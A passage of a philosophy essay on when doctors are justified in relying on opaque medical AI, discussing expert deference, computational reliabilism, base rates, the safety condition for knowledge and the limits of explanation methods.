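Hardwig adds, more controversially, that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the diagnosis, since the case for it gets no stronger when the patient learns that the cardiologist has a scan. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to him, treats the layperson's good reasons as evidence. That seems right for the patient, because hearing a competent cardiologist's diagnosis should make her more confident of it. But Hardwig is right that nobody should count the scan and the patient's confidence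 in the cardiologist as two separate pieces of evidence.

Experts defer in this way too. Hardwig describes a particle-physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups went through more than two million pictures to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig writes that an expert is an expert partly because "he so often takes the role of the layman within his own field". So the oncologist is not being unprofessional merely by deferring.

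### Ross's case for opaque AI

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, uses Hardwig's argument to defend some uses of opaque AI. Other philosophers had been debating whether it is a double standard to demand more transparency from AI than from an ordinary person making a decision. Ross thinks specialists are the better comparison, because people already accept that they can't follow a specialist's reasoning. For example, people leave their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane, even though they don't know how the forecast was made and could lose a lot if it is wrong.

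Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a source is trustworthy. A patient who could follow all of her doctor's reasoning would not need to trust her doctor. Patients can't do this, so they depend on medical schools and licensing boards to keep incompetent people out of the profession. If institutions can establish that a human expert is trustworthy without making the expert's reasoning transparent, they may be able to do the same for an AI system. Refusing to use opaque systems wherever someone could get hurt would also harm people, because they would go without better diagnoses or earlier disaster warnings. Ross sees no special reason to refuse opaque AI while accepting opaque human experts.

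Transparency has other uses, though. Someone whose bank rejected her loan application may want to know why, so that she can correct a mistake or appeal. An assurance that the bank's system is generally trustworthy won't help her do either.

Ross turns Hardwig's description of the layperson into three tests for using an opaque system where the stakes are significant. She doesn't conclude that such systems are acceptable everywhere.

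| Test | The layperson's situation | What must be true of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | She has not done the reasoning herself | Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the intended scale |
| No substitute | She is not capable of doing it | Transparent models can't, in practice, do the task |
| No explanation | She can't assess the expert's evidence or see how it supports the conclusion | Nobody can explain the model satisfactorily in the time the task allows |

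The tests do not really follow from Hardwig. He lists the layperson's limitations as obstacles that don't prevent her from believing rationally, whereas Ross treats them as conditions she must meet. A patient who is a cardiologist may still accept a colleague's diagnosis. Bell's (2026) thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, reconstructs Ross's reasoning and points out another difficulty in moving from people to machines. If the only requirement were that nobody had done the task before, people could hand it to an opaque system even when doing it themselves would take little effort.

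A better justification for the tests is that people shouldn't give up transparency by using an opaque model when a transparent one would do just as well. Similarly, Ross says that the lack of an explanation must come from an inability to explain the model, not from an unwillingness to spend money on explaining it.

### What the tests rule out

Ross says that her framework rules against many of the "notoriously problematic" uses of opaque AI, but she doesn't list them. The tasks she discusses include reviewing loan applications, evaluating job candidates and deploying police. Whether these fail the scale test depends on the details. A bank that screens a few hundred applications a month would fail, because loan officers have always done that, while a company that screens millions might pass. A parole board that considers prisoners one at a time would presumably fail as well. UnitedHealth's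 nH Predict would have trouble passing the explanation test to the extent that the company kept the model's workings secret.

The no-substitute test could rule out far more. Ross quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. If Rudin was right, almost no high-stakes use of black boxes would have passed the test at the time. Ross replies that nothing guarantees a transparent model will perform as well, and that whether one does depends partly on what researchers can build.

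Read literally, the scale test also rules out the oncologist's system, because doctors already estimate their patients' risk of relapse. That would be a strange result if the system were more accurate than the doctors. The guidelines near the end of Ross's article handle the case better. The criteria are whether the context is ethically significant, whether a transparent process, human or artificial, could do the task as well and as fairly, and whether the benefits of success outweigh the harm of failure. Ross also wants the benefits to outweigh the harm of not doing the task at all, which is odd, because that harm is normally a reason to do it.

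Under these guidelines, the oncologist may use the system if it predicts relapse better than her usual estimate and every other transparent method. But she needs evidence to know whether it does, and she has sound evidence only in variant A.

### Institutions in place of understanding

A useless system could pass all three tests. An opaque program that supposedly predicts earthquakes to the hour would pass, because nobody has ever made such predictions, no transparent model can make them, and nobody could explain the program in time to act on a warning. Ross therefore needs the institutions to show that a system works.

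Ross describes two safeguards that help laypeople choose among human experts. Professional bodies certify experts and can revoke their credentials, and independent experts who agree are more likely to be right. Several organisations already write standards for AI that could grow into a form of certification. But she admits that people trust licensing boards because of their long history, and opaque AI has had only a "short and checkered past".

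She tentatively suggests measuring a system's experience in epochs, meaning complete passes through its training data, instead of years. This would not work, because a doctor's years in practice matter only insofar as they bring new patients, and each epoch repeats the same cases. A thousand epochs show only how well the system fits its training data. The vendor in variant C produced its misleading figures this way.

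Agreement between systems is more promising. Suppose that three systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When all three agree, the probability that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.98.

If the models all learned from the same hospital's records and make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%. Ross therefore asks for models with different designs and different training data, and says it is unclear whether enough exist. She would also keep people involved to make value judgements and watch for biased results.

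### Who can answer for the result?

A licensing board can question a human expert and, if necessary, strike them off. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that with opaque AI there may be no such person to answer for the result. She is writing about scientists who collaborate, and who have to trust their colleagues because they can't double-check everything. By trust she means the kind that only a person can betray, for instance by inventing data.

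A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the engineers who built it, much as a layperson trusts an expert, because they know how it works and can defend their design choices. But if she uses an AI system that is essentially opaque, meaning that no human could know all the steps that matter, she relies on results that nobody, including its developers, can fully defend.

Koskinen's main illustration is a printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. The reason the patch works is not entirely clear. A scientist will probably notice if her classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but she may miss a subtler mistake, and she can't monitor the process that produced it. A classifier may also draw distinctions that involve moral or social values, and no person can take informed responsibility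 for those distinctions.

In a reply to Koskinen, Peters (2024) objects that human minds are opaque too. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to amyloid plaques on the scan, describe her training on thousands of other scans and cite her accurate record. But she can't list everything that influenced her, and something irrelevant may have influenced her without her noticing. Peters argues that if her reasons are good enough, the same sort of reasons should be good enough for an opaque system, and developers can in principle provide them using software that highlights the features behind its output.

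Koskinen replies that scientists don't accept a colleague's unexplained mental processes as a justification. They want one that others can examine. The plaques provide this, because another radiologist can look at them and decide whether they support the diagnosis. The neuroradiologist's training and record don't, since they show only that she is usually right. Peters's comparison therefore depends on whether highlighting software can supply a justification as good as the plaques.

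Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let developers escape responsibility by pointing to their system's opacity. Koskinen has replied that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for releasing a tool whose results they can't answer for. This distinction is useful in medicine, where a hospital might win damages from a vendor even though nobody at the company could explain why the system had classed a particular patient as high risk.

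### The AlphaFold2 counterexample

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, answers Koskinen with a counterexample from scientific practice. Scientists rely on AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, although its inner workings are opaque. Ortmann argues that they need convincing empirical evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and need to be able to trust the researchers who tested it, but don't need to trust someone who understands everything the network has learned. In one competition, for example, entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have recently worked out but not yet made public, so they can't look up the answers.

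This is a convincing reply about reliability. Scientists still have to trust people, but they trust those who tested the system instead of those who understand how it works. Hardwig's chain of authority also ends, though not quite as he asked, with people who have evidence that the system is usually right. There may still be nobody who has evidence for a particular structure that is independent of the system.

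Protein structures are a favourable case, however, because experiments can settle what shape a protein has and nobody's moral values affect the answer. A parole score can be accurate and still depend on something it should ignore, such as a postcode that stands in for race. Koskinen's worry about values therefore still applies to many of the cases that concern Ross.

Scientists also have later chances to catch a mistake. Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that they mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value and build further models on them, but that in drug discovery, for example, experiments follow much later. A wrong prediction may well be discovered before any patient takes the drug. The oncologist's patient lacks this protection because nobody may ever learn whether the prediction about her was right.

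### Testimony or an instrument reading?

Even a thoroughly tested system's output may differ in kind from a colleague's advice. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, explain the difference using the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of assertion. On this theory, someone who asserts a claim becomes responsible for defending it with reasons and for acting in line with it. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but isn't really making that claim, because the child has no idea that it is a reason to run.

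Most philosophers who write about AI agree that a machine can't be morally responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady argue that, if so, it can't take on the commitment that assertion requires, so it can't testify. They call this the testimony gap. They say the machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for it. People overlook the gap because a manufacturer, regulator or colleague has usually vouched for the machine already. Anyone who vouches must be prepared to defend the output, and "the machine said so" can at best excuse them for having been wrong, not justify the claim.

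Another of Brandom's examples shows that "evidentially worthless" is too strong. A trained parrot squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. It doesn't understand what it is saying, but someone who has noticed how reliable it is can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. The squawk is evidence for her whether or not anyone vouches for the parrot. Sparrow and Flenady accept the inference but hold that the person who draws it is responsible for it. Their argument is best understood as being about who must defend a belief based on a machine's output, which is always a person. They even allow that a person may be able to vouch for a machine without fully explaining how it works, if someone whose judgement her peers respect has found it reliable over time.

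This suggests treating the output as an instrument reading, like a thermometer's. Whether the oncologist treats it that way or as a colleague's opinion affects what grounds she needs for relying on it. If a colleague tells her that the patient is at high risk, she needs reason to think that he is competent and honest. She can ask him what he noticed on the slide and whether he took the lymph nodes into account, and if he can't answer, she will think less of his opinion.

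An instrument can be out of order or unsuitable for the job, as a clinical thermometer is for checking an oven, but it can't be dishonest. To rely on a reading, a doctor needs reason to think that someone has tested the instrument against known cases, that it still works properly, that it suits patients like hers, and that she knows what the reading means, though she doesn't need to know the physics behind it.

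In variant B she lacks adequate grounds on either model. She has no test results, so she can't treat "high risk" as a sound reading. Treating the system as a new colleague doesn't help either, because a hospital would have checked a new colleague's licence and references before he treated patients.

Neither model fits perfectly. Bell recommends reasoning about an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier when the question is about the role it plays. Someone choosing between two systems can look at their track records, their possible biases and whether other systems agree, much as she would with two experts. The comparison is less useful for questions about how a system's construction, such as its training, affects its reliability. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically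 new. The instrument model is safer for the oncologist because it directs her to the tests. If a system can also answer her questions in fluent English, its answers are further outputs, and she needs evidence that those are reliable too.

The difference matters less if an oncologist uses the system only for ideas. Koskinen agrees with Duede that opacity is harmless when scientists take a hypothesis from an AI system and then justify it by other means. The same is true when the oncologist treats the prediction only as a reason to re-examine the slides.

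### Deferring on someone else's behalf

Hardwig's layperson defers to a cardiologist about his own heart, and he suffers if the cardiologist is wrong. When the oncologist defers to an algorithm about a patient's cancer, the patient suffers if the algorithm is wrong. The oncologist is also an expert on cancer, even if she is a layperson about software.

An expert's own competence weakens the argument for deferring to an algorithm. Hardwig can recommend deference so broadly because the layperson's judgement is poor. He says that even if a layperson picks a lesser expert by mistake, that expert's opinion will still be better than the layperson's. An oncologist can't assume the same of an algorithm. The more accurate she is, the higher the threshold for deferring, so evidence that would justify a layperson in deferring may be too weak for her.

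The patient is also in a less secure position than Hardwig's layperson. In variant B she can't tell that her doctor has no good reasons to rely on the system. Hardwig accepts that a layperson can rationally believe an expert who lacks good reasons, so the patient has made no mistake. But she is treating her doctor's licence, which the doctor earned by learning medicine, as an assurance about software the doctor has never checked.

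A doctor who simply tells a patient "You are at high risk" makes the claim her own and owes the patient a defence of it. She could instead say that a computer system has put the patient in its high-risk group and that she has seen no evidence of how well it works. The patient could then decide how much to rely on the result, though she would probably ask why her doctor had used the system at all.

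## Can a good track record justify believing an opaque system?

In variant A, the oncologist has seen good evidence that her system works. Computational reliabilism is the best-known argument that this evidence entitles her to believe what the system predicts about a patient, even though she can't follow how it reached the prediction. The argument builds on a theory of justification that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1979.

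Goldman's process reliabilism holds that a belief needs only external justification, which it has if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a dog across the street is justified in believing a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about retinas. Someone who believes it only because she would like to meet a dog is not justified.

### Trusting the process without checking the steps

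In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply Goldman's idea to computer simulations. They start from an old problem in mathematics. Mathematicians make claims about all the whole numbers, which nobody could check one by one, so they rely on methods such as mathematical induction. That raises the question of what makes those methods valid. Computer results raise a similar problem because a program may go through far more steps than anyone could check.

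A person might not know a program's steps because she has no access to them, for instance because the computer discards them too quickly. Even with full access, she might be unable to *survey* them, that is, to check them all in a finite time. Someone who understands a computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that only displays "hello world", but no human could do this for most of the programs scientists use. So if justification required surveying the steps, scientists would rarely be justified in believing a simulation's results.

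Durán and Formanek therefore drop the requirement to survey every step. They hold that if a person's belief in a claim at a given time results from a reliable computational process, the person is justified in believing the claim at that time.

Durán and Jongsma illustrate this with "dose-AI", an imaginary opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. The medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because it came from an algorithm that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They also repeat the 2018 article's claim that the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those from an unreliable system that has been lucky so far.

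Suppose that one system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and another only guesses. The reliable system has about a 60% chance of getting ten questions in a row right, and the guessing system has about one chance in a thousand. Ten correct answers are therefore strong evidence of reliability, but they can mislead. If both systems have answered all ten correctly, the first still has a 95% chance of getting the next one right and the second a 50% chance. And if a vendor tried out a thousand guessing systems, there would be a 62% chance that at least one got all ten right, and the vendor could publish that one's results.

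"Most of the time" is also vague. Schmidt and Blatt object that the theory has no adequate threshold for reliability. A process that produced true beliefs 51% of the time would meet the minimum, but no hospital would accept chemotherapy doses from it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a system is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow its calculations step by step.

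Verification and validation both compare a program's output with answers people already have. Verification uses known solutions. If a protocol prescribes 75 milligrams of a drug per square metre of body surface, and a patient has 1.8 square metres, dose-AI should return 135 milligrams. Validation uses data from the world, such as how patients fared on the doses dose-AI recommended. A program that applies the wrong protocol without error could pass verification and fail validation.

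Robustness analysis tests whether a result reflects the thing being studied or an accident of the model. For example, a technician could scan the same tumour slide on two machines. If the oncologist's system returned "high risk" for one scan and "low risk" for the other, it would be responding to the scanner and not just the tumour. Schmidt and Blatt note that such tests may also have to cover deliberate attempts to fool a system, and continue for as long as people use it.

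A track record usually means a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and it doesn't automatically transfer from one hospital to another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A Danish doctor who relied on the American record would have been using evidence about a different setting.

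The last source is expert knowledge. An experienced oncologist might look through a hundred of dose-AI's recommendations and find one that would be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. Durán and Jongsma give this source the most weight because medicine depends so heavily on expert judgement. Expert knowledge is less helpful when the system is supposed to be better than the experts, because they can't assume the system is wrong whenever they disagree with it.

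Durán and Jongsma would add transparency to the list. They call it necessary, but say elsewhere in the article that computational reliabilism does not require it.

### Reliability that nobody has noticed

The formal statement doesn't mention the oncologist's evidence, so taken alone it implies that her belief in variant B is justified. But Durán and Formanek also expect people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt trace this expectation to the "JJ principle", roughly the idea that a person is justified in believing something only if she is also justified in believing that she is justified. The oncologist in variant B fails this requirement because she has no validation study, robustness test or record to cite.

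Computational reliabilism requires users to be able to cite evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Durán, in *Beyond Transparency*, calls the theory "externalist", which might suggest that the oncologist needs no evidence of her own. But Schmidt and Blatt point out that the theory is external partly in another sense, because most of the evidence comes from outside the algorithm.

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability alone does not justify a belief. His best-known example is Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects who has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day, Norman's power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to hold this belief because, as far as Norman can tell, it would be an accident if it were true.

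Keith Lehrer's example is closer to medical software. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp does not know why he has these thoughts and never checks them against a thermometer. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer denies that he knows it.

Reliabilists reply that Norman has a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. He presumably knows that people don't usually learn where the President is by clairvoyance, so he ought to be suspicious. Reliabilists also argue that if everyone needed evidence that their faculties were reliable, small children would know almost nothing. A toddler who sees a dog has never tested her eyesight, yet most people would say she knows the dog is there.

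Another response is to ask whose reliability it is. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* contrasts process reliabilists with virtue reliabilists, who hold that a true belief is knowledge only if it stems from the believer's own cognitive ability. Truetemp contributes no ability, since the surgeon and the device do everything. In variant A, the oncologist contributes some ability because she has read the evidence and judged that it applies to her patient, whereas in variant B the credit belongs to the engineers.

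These cases bear on what the oncologist may do, even though they don't settle what justification is. Suppose Norman ran an airport and closed it because he had a feeling that there was a bomb on a plane. Even a philosopher who thought his belief was justified might want him to have a reason he could give the passengers. The toddler has no such responsibilities. The oncologist also has less excuse than Truetemp, because she knows her belief comes from a device and could ask someone for its test results.

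Some American doctors are under pressure to act on scores they can't assess in this way. Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, discuss programs that predict whether a patient is likely to misuse opioids. Doctors can't tell whether a high score is justified for a particular patient, because they don't see how the program arrived at it and the data behind it may not reflect the patient's drug use. Some patients have lost their medication or their doctor because of these scores. The problem is worse here than in variant B because there are positive reasons to doubt that the scores are reliable.

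### What outside evidence leaves out

Alvarado doubts that evidence from outside a system can fully replace knowledge of how it works. As Schmidt and Blatt describe the objection, people need some basic information about the inner workings to understand "the sources and the nature of possible errors".

For example, two sepsis monitors could each be correct for 90% of patients. One makes its mistakes more or less at random, while the other fails mainly in patients whose medication slows the heart. A doctor who knows only the 90% figure would trust the two monitors equally. If she knew that the second one depended heavily on heart rate, she would know to be careful when using it for patients on such medication.

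Schmidt and Blatt partly accept the objection. They want developers to give certifiers a "construction model", which lists a system's main components and design choices, the problems its developers foresee, and what they have done about them. This is far less than a full explanation of each output, but it would be enough to show that a sepsis monitor used heart rate.

In a 2025 article defending his theory, Durán wrote that a reliable process includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. This seems right, and it lets him partly accommodate Alvarado, because knowledge of the design can then count as evidence about the process. It also makes the theory more demanding, because a hospital's own staff and patients are part of the process, so the hospital can't learn how reliable the process is from the vendor's figures alone. Schmidt and Blatt remark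 that Durán does not work out the consequences.

The philosophers Baron and Fan have had a similar disagreement. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron thinks people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Fan thinks its opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Medicine offers Baron some support. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise patients' moods, although nobody understands very well why it works (Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, *Three observations about justifying AI*, 2022). But a sound inductive basis requires future cases to resemble past ones in the ways that matter, and it is hard to know which ways matter without knowing anything about how the system works.

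### How confident to be in the system

Ferrario proposes that the right attitude toward a system's trustworthiness is a credence, a belief held with a certain degree of confidence, rather than outright belief or disbelief. He distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness, which nobody knows, from its trustworthiness as its users perceive it. A credence is justified if and only if it comes from an assessment process that tends to make perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness.

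Suppose a hospital committee has given 50 systems an 80% chance of being trustworthy. If about 40 of them turned out to be trustworthy, the committee's confidence was well calibrated. If only 25 did, its assessment process was poor, and its next 80% estimate would not be justified even if that system was excellent.

This account fits the earlier example, in which an expert should defer to a tool only if it is more than 62.5% likely to be good. She needed a probability that her evidence supported, and Ferrario explains the conditions a process must meet to produce one.

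The account is harder to apply to variant C. If doctors who read vendors' reports carefully usually reach the right level of confidence, the oncologist's credence in the system is justified, even though the system is bad. Her belief in the prediction can still lack external justification, because she judged the system by one process, and she and the system arrived at "high risk" by another. If vendors often conceal their mistakes, however, neither process is reliable.

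Ferrario's account is difficult to apply in practice because a doctor will rarely be able to show that her way of assessing systems is reliable. Most hospitals have not assessed 50 comparable systems, and they may never discover how trustworthy the ones they bought were.

### From the average patient to this one

A doctor has to decide what to believe about one patient, but even excellent evidence about a system describes how it performs across many. The simplest mistake is to treat the system's overall accuracy as the chance that a particular result is right.

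A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity detects 90% of the people who have a disease and correctly gives a negative result to 95% of those who don't. The table shows the results when doctors use such a test on 10,000 people in a population where the disease is rare, and on 10,000 in a clinic where it is common.

| | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
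| True positive results | 90 | 1,800 |
| False positive results | 495 | 400 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 15% | 82% |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 99.9% | 97% |
| Proportion of all results that are right | 95% | 94% |

In general, the chance that a positive result is right is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

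At 1% prevalence this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. The test is identical in both columns. A doctor who moved from the clinic to a screening programme and trusted positive results as much as before would be wrong about most of the patients she diagnosed as ill. Yet a slightly higher proportion of all results are correct in the screening programme, because nearly everyone there is healthy and the test usually gives healthy people a negative result.

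Any theory that ties justification to the reliability of a process needs a way to decide which process counts, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. In the screening programme, believing whatever the test indicates leads to true beliefs 95% of the time, but believing the test when it is positive does so only 15% of the time. A doctor who believes a positive result is doing both. It seems clear that she should use the 15% figure, because she knows the result is positive.

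*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) argues that medical AI should not report only its most likely label. A system that did so would report "no disease" for patients with a 15% chance of a serious infection, even though some doctors would want to treat them.

Doctors can often look up prevalence, but it is harder to notice when a system is wrong about a particular kind of patient. Muralidharan and colleagues retell a case, published by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and others, of a model that predicted which patients would die of pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, and so recommended less aggressive treatment for them. In the records, patients with asthma had done better, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The model was more accurate on average than the alternative, but systematically wrong about this group.

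An ordinary validation study might well have missed the mistake. If researchers had tested the model on more records from the same hospitals, they would have found more asthma patients who survived, as the model predicted. The "low risk" prediction was accurate for patients who were going to receive intensive treatment, but dangerous as a reason to withhold it. Lithium differs because researchers can give the drug to some patients and not others and compare the results. To show that a prediction system is safe to act on, researchers may need to study what happens when doctors act on it.

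A model can also be accurate overall but do terribly for a small group. For example, a hypothetical model could be correct for 9,500 of 10,000 patients (95%) but only 120 of the 300 with asthma (40%), if it were correct for roughly 97% of the others.

A system with a good track record may still be unreliable for a group of patients that nobody thought to test. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes an invented case of a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell, lethargic and slightly confused. An AI triage system rates her at low risk of sepsis, so staff see other patients first, and a few hours later she develops septic shock. She had been taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and the system relied heavily on a fast heartbeat as a sign of sepsis. Investigators could not find out why the system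 had given her confusion little weight, because the vendor refused to disclose how the model worked.

A software update can create this kind of problem in a system that used to work well. In a scenario from *Update Opacity* (2026), an update changes how a triage system treats elderly patients, though its performance stays within the limits that regulators approved. A junior doctor doesn't know about the change and has evidence only about the old version. Four days after the update, the doctor sends a patient who should have gone to comprehensive care to be monitored instead, and the patient deteriorates. The vendor can show that the system met its specification, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system.

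Evidence about groups can still sometimes justify a belief about one person. Otherwise, doctors would have no grounds for most of what they believe about their patients, with or without AI. But the oncologist needs evidence about patients reasonably like hers, and she must take account of any defeaters. If a doctor knows that her patient takes beta-blockers and that the sepsis monitor depends on heart rate, the monitor's average accuracy no longer justifies believing that this patient is at low risk. If she knows neither fact, her belief may be justified even though it is false.

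### Could she easily have been wrong?

Schmidt and colleagues argue that the oncologist doesn't *know* her patient is at high risk, even in variant A. Their argument relies on a version of the safety condition, which many philosophers consider necessary for knowledge.

A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong. *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility* defines this in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been. A person's belief is safe if it is true in the vast majority of worlds very similar to ours in which the person holds it. In the usual example of an unsafe belief, Henry is driving through a district where the locals have put up fake barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real one and thinks, "That's a barn". *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* explains the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's view of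 such cases. Henry has used his eyesight well and his belief is true, but he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have looked at a fake one and believed the same thing.

Schmidt and colleagues call their version of the condition Safety* and apply it relative to the doctor's perspective. Suppose that engineers check the system every hour and it is in perfect order, so a malfunction is in fact a remote possibility. On the ordinary condition, the oncologist's belief that her patient is in the high-risk group may then be safe, even if she knows nothing about the engineers. Relative to her own perspective, the belief could still easily be false, because a faulty system might display "high risk" just as a working one does.

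One objection is that their argument would leave doctors knowing very little. A laboratory could mix up two blood samples, and the doctor who reads the result couldn't tell. Yet most people would say that she can learn from a blood test that a patient is anaemic. The natural reply is that she has other ways of catching the mistake, since she can repeat the test and may notice that the patient looks well. The oncologist has fewer such opportunities, because a high risk of relapse has no symptoms. But then AI differs from other tests only in degree, and the results of some conventional tests are surely just as difficult to check.

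Another objection is that a highly reliable system malfunctions too rarely for the risk to matter, but lotteries suggest that even a tiny chance of error can matter. Someone who holds one ticket in a million has an excellent reason to think it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she *knows* it will before the draw. If they are right, even overwhelming statistical evidence may fall short of knowledge. The exact content of the oncologist's belief can also matter. She could easily be wrong to believe that the cancer will return without chemotherapy, even when the system is working perfectly, because many high-risk patients never relapse. But if she believes only that her patient belongs to a group with a raised risk, she is wrong mainly when something has gone wrong with the system or the slide.

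The argument also suggests making malfunctions easier to notice. A hospital could, for example, run a few slides with known results through the system every morning, as laboratories test their equipment with control samples. The oncologist would then have reason to think that the system was working that day, and not only that it had worked in the study.

### Does a doctor need knowledge?

Even if Schmidt and colleagues are right, the oncologist might still be permitted to rely on the system. Their view would rule this out only if people needed knowledge to act. Some philosophers, including John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, hold that a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it, but doctors constantly act on things they don't know. For example, a physician who gives antibiotics to a baby with a 15% risk of sepsis doesn't know that the baby will become ill.

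Hawthorne and Stanley's supporters can reply that the physician does know something relevant, namely that the risk is about 15%. The oncologist may not have even that much, because a malfunction would make the system's estimate meaningless. How much this matters depends on how likely a malfunction is. Suppose that when the system is working, patients with her patient's result have a 30% risk of relapse without chemotherapy. When it is malfunctioning, the result carries no information and the risk is the average one, 10%. If there is a 1% chance that this result came from a malfunction, the risk she should act on is

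0.99 × 30% + 0.01 × 10% = 29.8%.

If an oncologist and her patient have decided that chemotherapy is worthwhile above a 25% risk, the possibility of a malfunction doesn't change what they should do. It would change this only if the chance of a malfunction were above 25%. So this doubt can prevent the oncologist from knowing that her patient is at high risk but have almost no effect on which treatment is right.

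Requiring knowledge therefore seems too strict when a well-supported probability is enough. But the oncologist in variant B does not meet even this weaker requirement, having no grounds for saying that the chance of a malfunction is 1% rather than 40%, or that the risk in a working system's high-risk group is 30%.

Knowledge may matter more when the oncologist talks to her patient. *Beyond Automation* argues that patients cannot meaningfully consent to a decision if doctors present the information with unjustified certainty. It also argues that the relevant question is whether a system's probability can count as knowledge "for this decision, in this patient, under these conditions". If it can't, the oncologist can say "The test suggests that your risk is around 30%, though it is sometimes wrong" instead of "You are at high risk". Her patient might choose differently after hearing the more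 cautious version.

### Systems that signal their own uncertainty

A doctor could make better use of a system's track record if she knew which of its outputs were doubtful. In a commentary on Durán and Jongsma's article, the philosopher Thomas Grote argued that medical AI systems should signal when their outputs are uncertain.

Many systems don't communicate their uncertainty well. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains that a standard classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and developers usually present the most probable one as the prediction. A slide rated 51% likely to be cancerous can then look the same to the doctor as one rated 99%. Displaying the probabilities would help, but modern neural networks for medical imaging tend to be overconfident, and nobody can detect this from a single output. The article also calls a system that always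 gives a confident answer unfalsifiable "from the outside". This is an exaggeration, because researchers can compare the answers with what later happened to the patients.

Such comparisons can also show whether a system's uncertainty signals are reliable. Suppose a system is correct for 900 of 1,000 patients and marks 200 of its results as uncertain. If it is correct for 130 of those 200, it is correct for 770 of the other 800. A doctor can then be 96% confident in an unmarked result, but should be only 65% confident in a marked one and look for more evidence. If the marks were useless, both figures would be 90%. The signals therefore need validation too, and a vendor who reports only the system's 90% overall accuracy omits information that would help the doctor with an individual patient.

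Bioethics Today's *Computer Says* suggests that AI could also notify staff when it lacks data they would need to justify a course of action for an individual patient. In the emergency department, a note that the sepsis prediction did not account for the patient's medication might have led someone to ask about beta-blockers.

That would have worked only if the developers had realised that medication mattered. Uncertainty signals are most useful for cases that are ambiguous or unlike the training data, and the asthma patients were neither. Patients like them consistently survived in the pneumonia model's records, so the model could have rated them as low-risk with great confidence.

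## Can an explanation or an independent check supply the missing justification?

A doctor who saw that the pneumonia model treated asthma as a good sign would have had reason to doubt its prediction, even if the model reported high confidence. Perhaps an expert who lacks evidence that a system is reliable can make up for it by learning more about the particular output.

The oncologist could look for an explanation of how the system reached its output, such as her patient's slide with the most influential cells marked in red. She could instead look for a justification in medical terms, that is, reasons to think the output is correct, whether or not the system used them. For "high risk", these might be that the tumour is large and has spread to the lymph nodes. Or she could check, without relying on the system, whether the output is true.

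### Explaining one opaque system with another

Explanations of opaque systems often come from a second program, which uses the system's inputs and outputs to estimate what influenced a result. Durán and Jongsma object that trust in the second program needs justification too. In their example, an opaque algorithm classifies moles, and an explaining program relates the classifications to each mole's size, shape and colour. The user sees an appealing heatmap or decision tree but has no reason yet to believe it describes the algorithm. The explaining program may have ignored variables that mattered, and it is as opaque to her as the algorithm was. A third program that explained the second would raise the same doubt. *Data over dialogue* (2025) similarly warns that explanation methods add "another layer of uncertainty".

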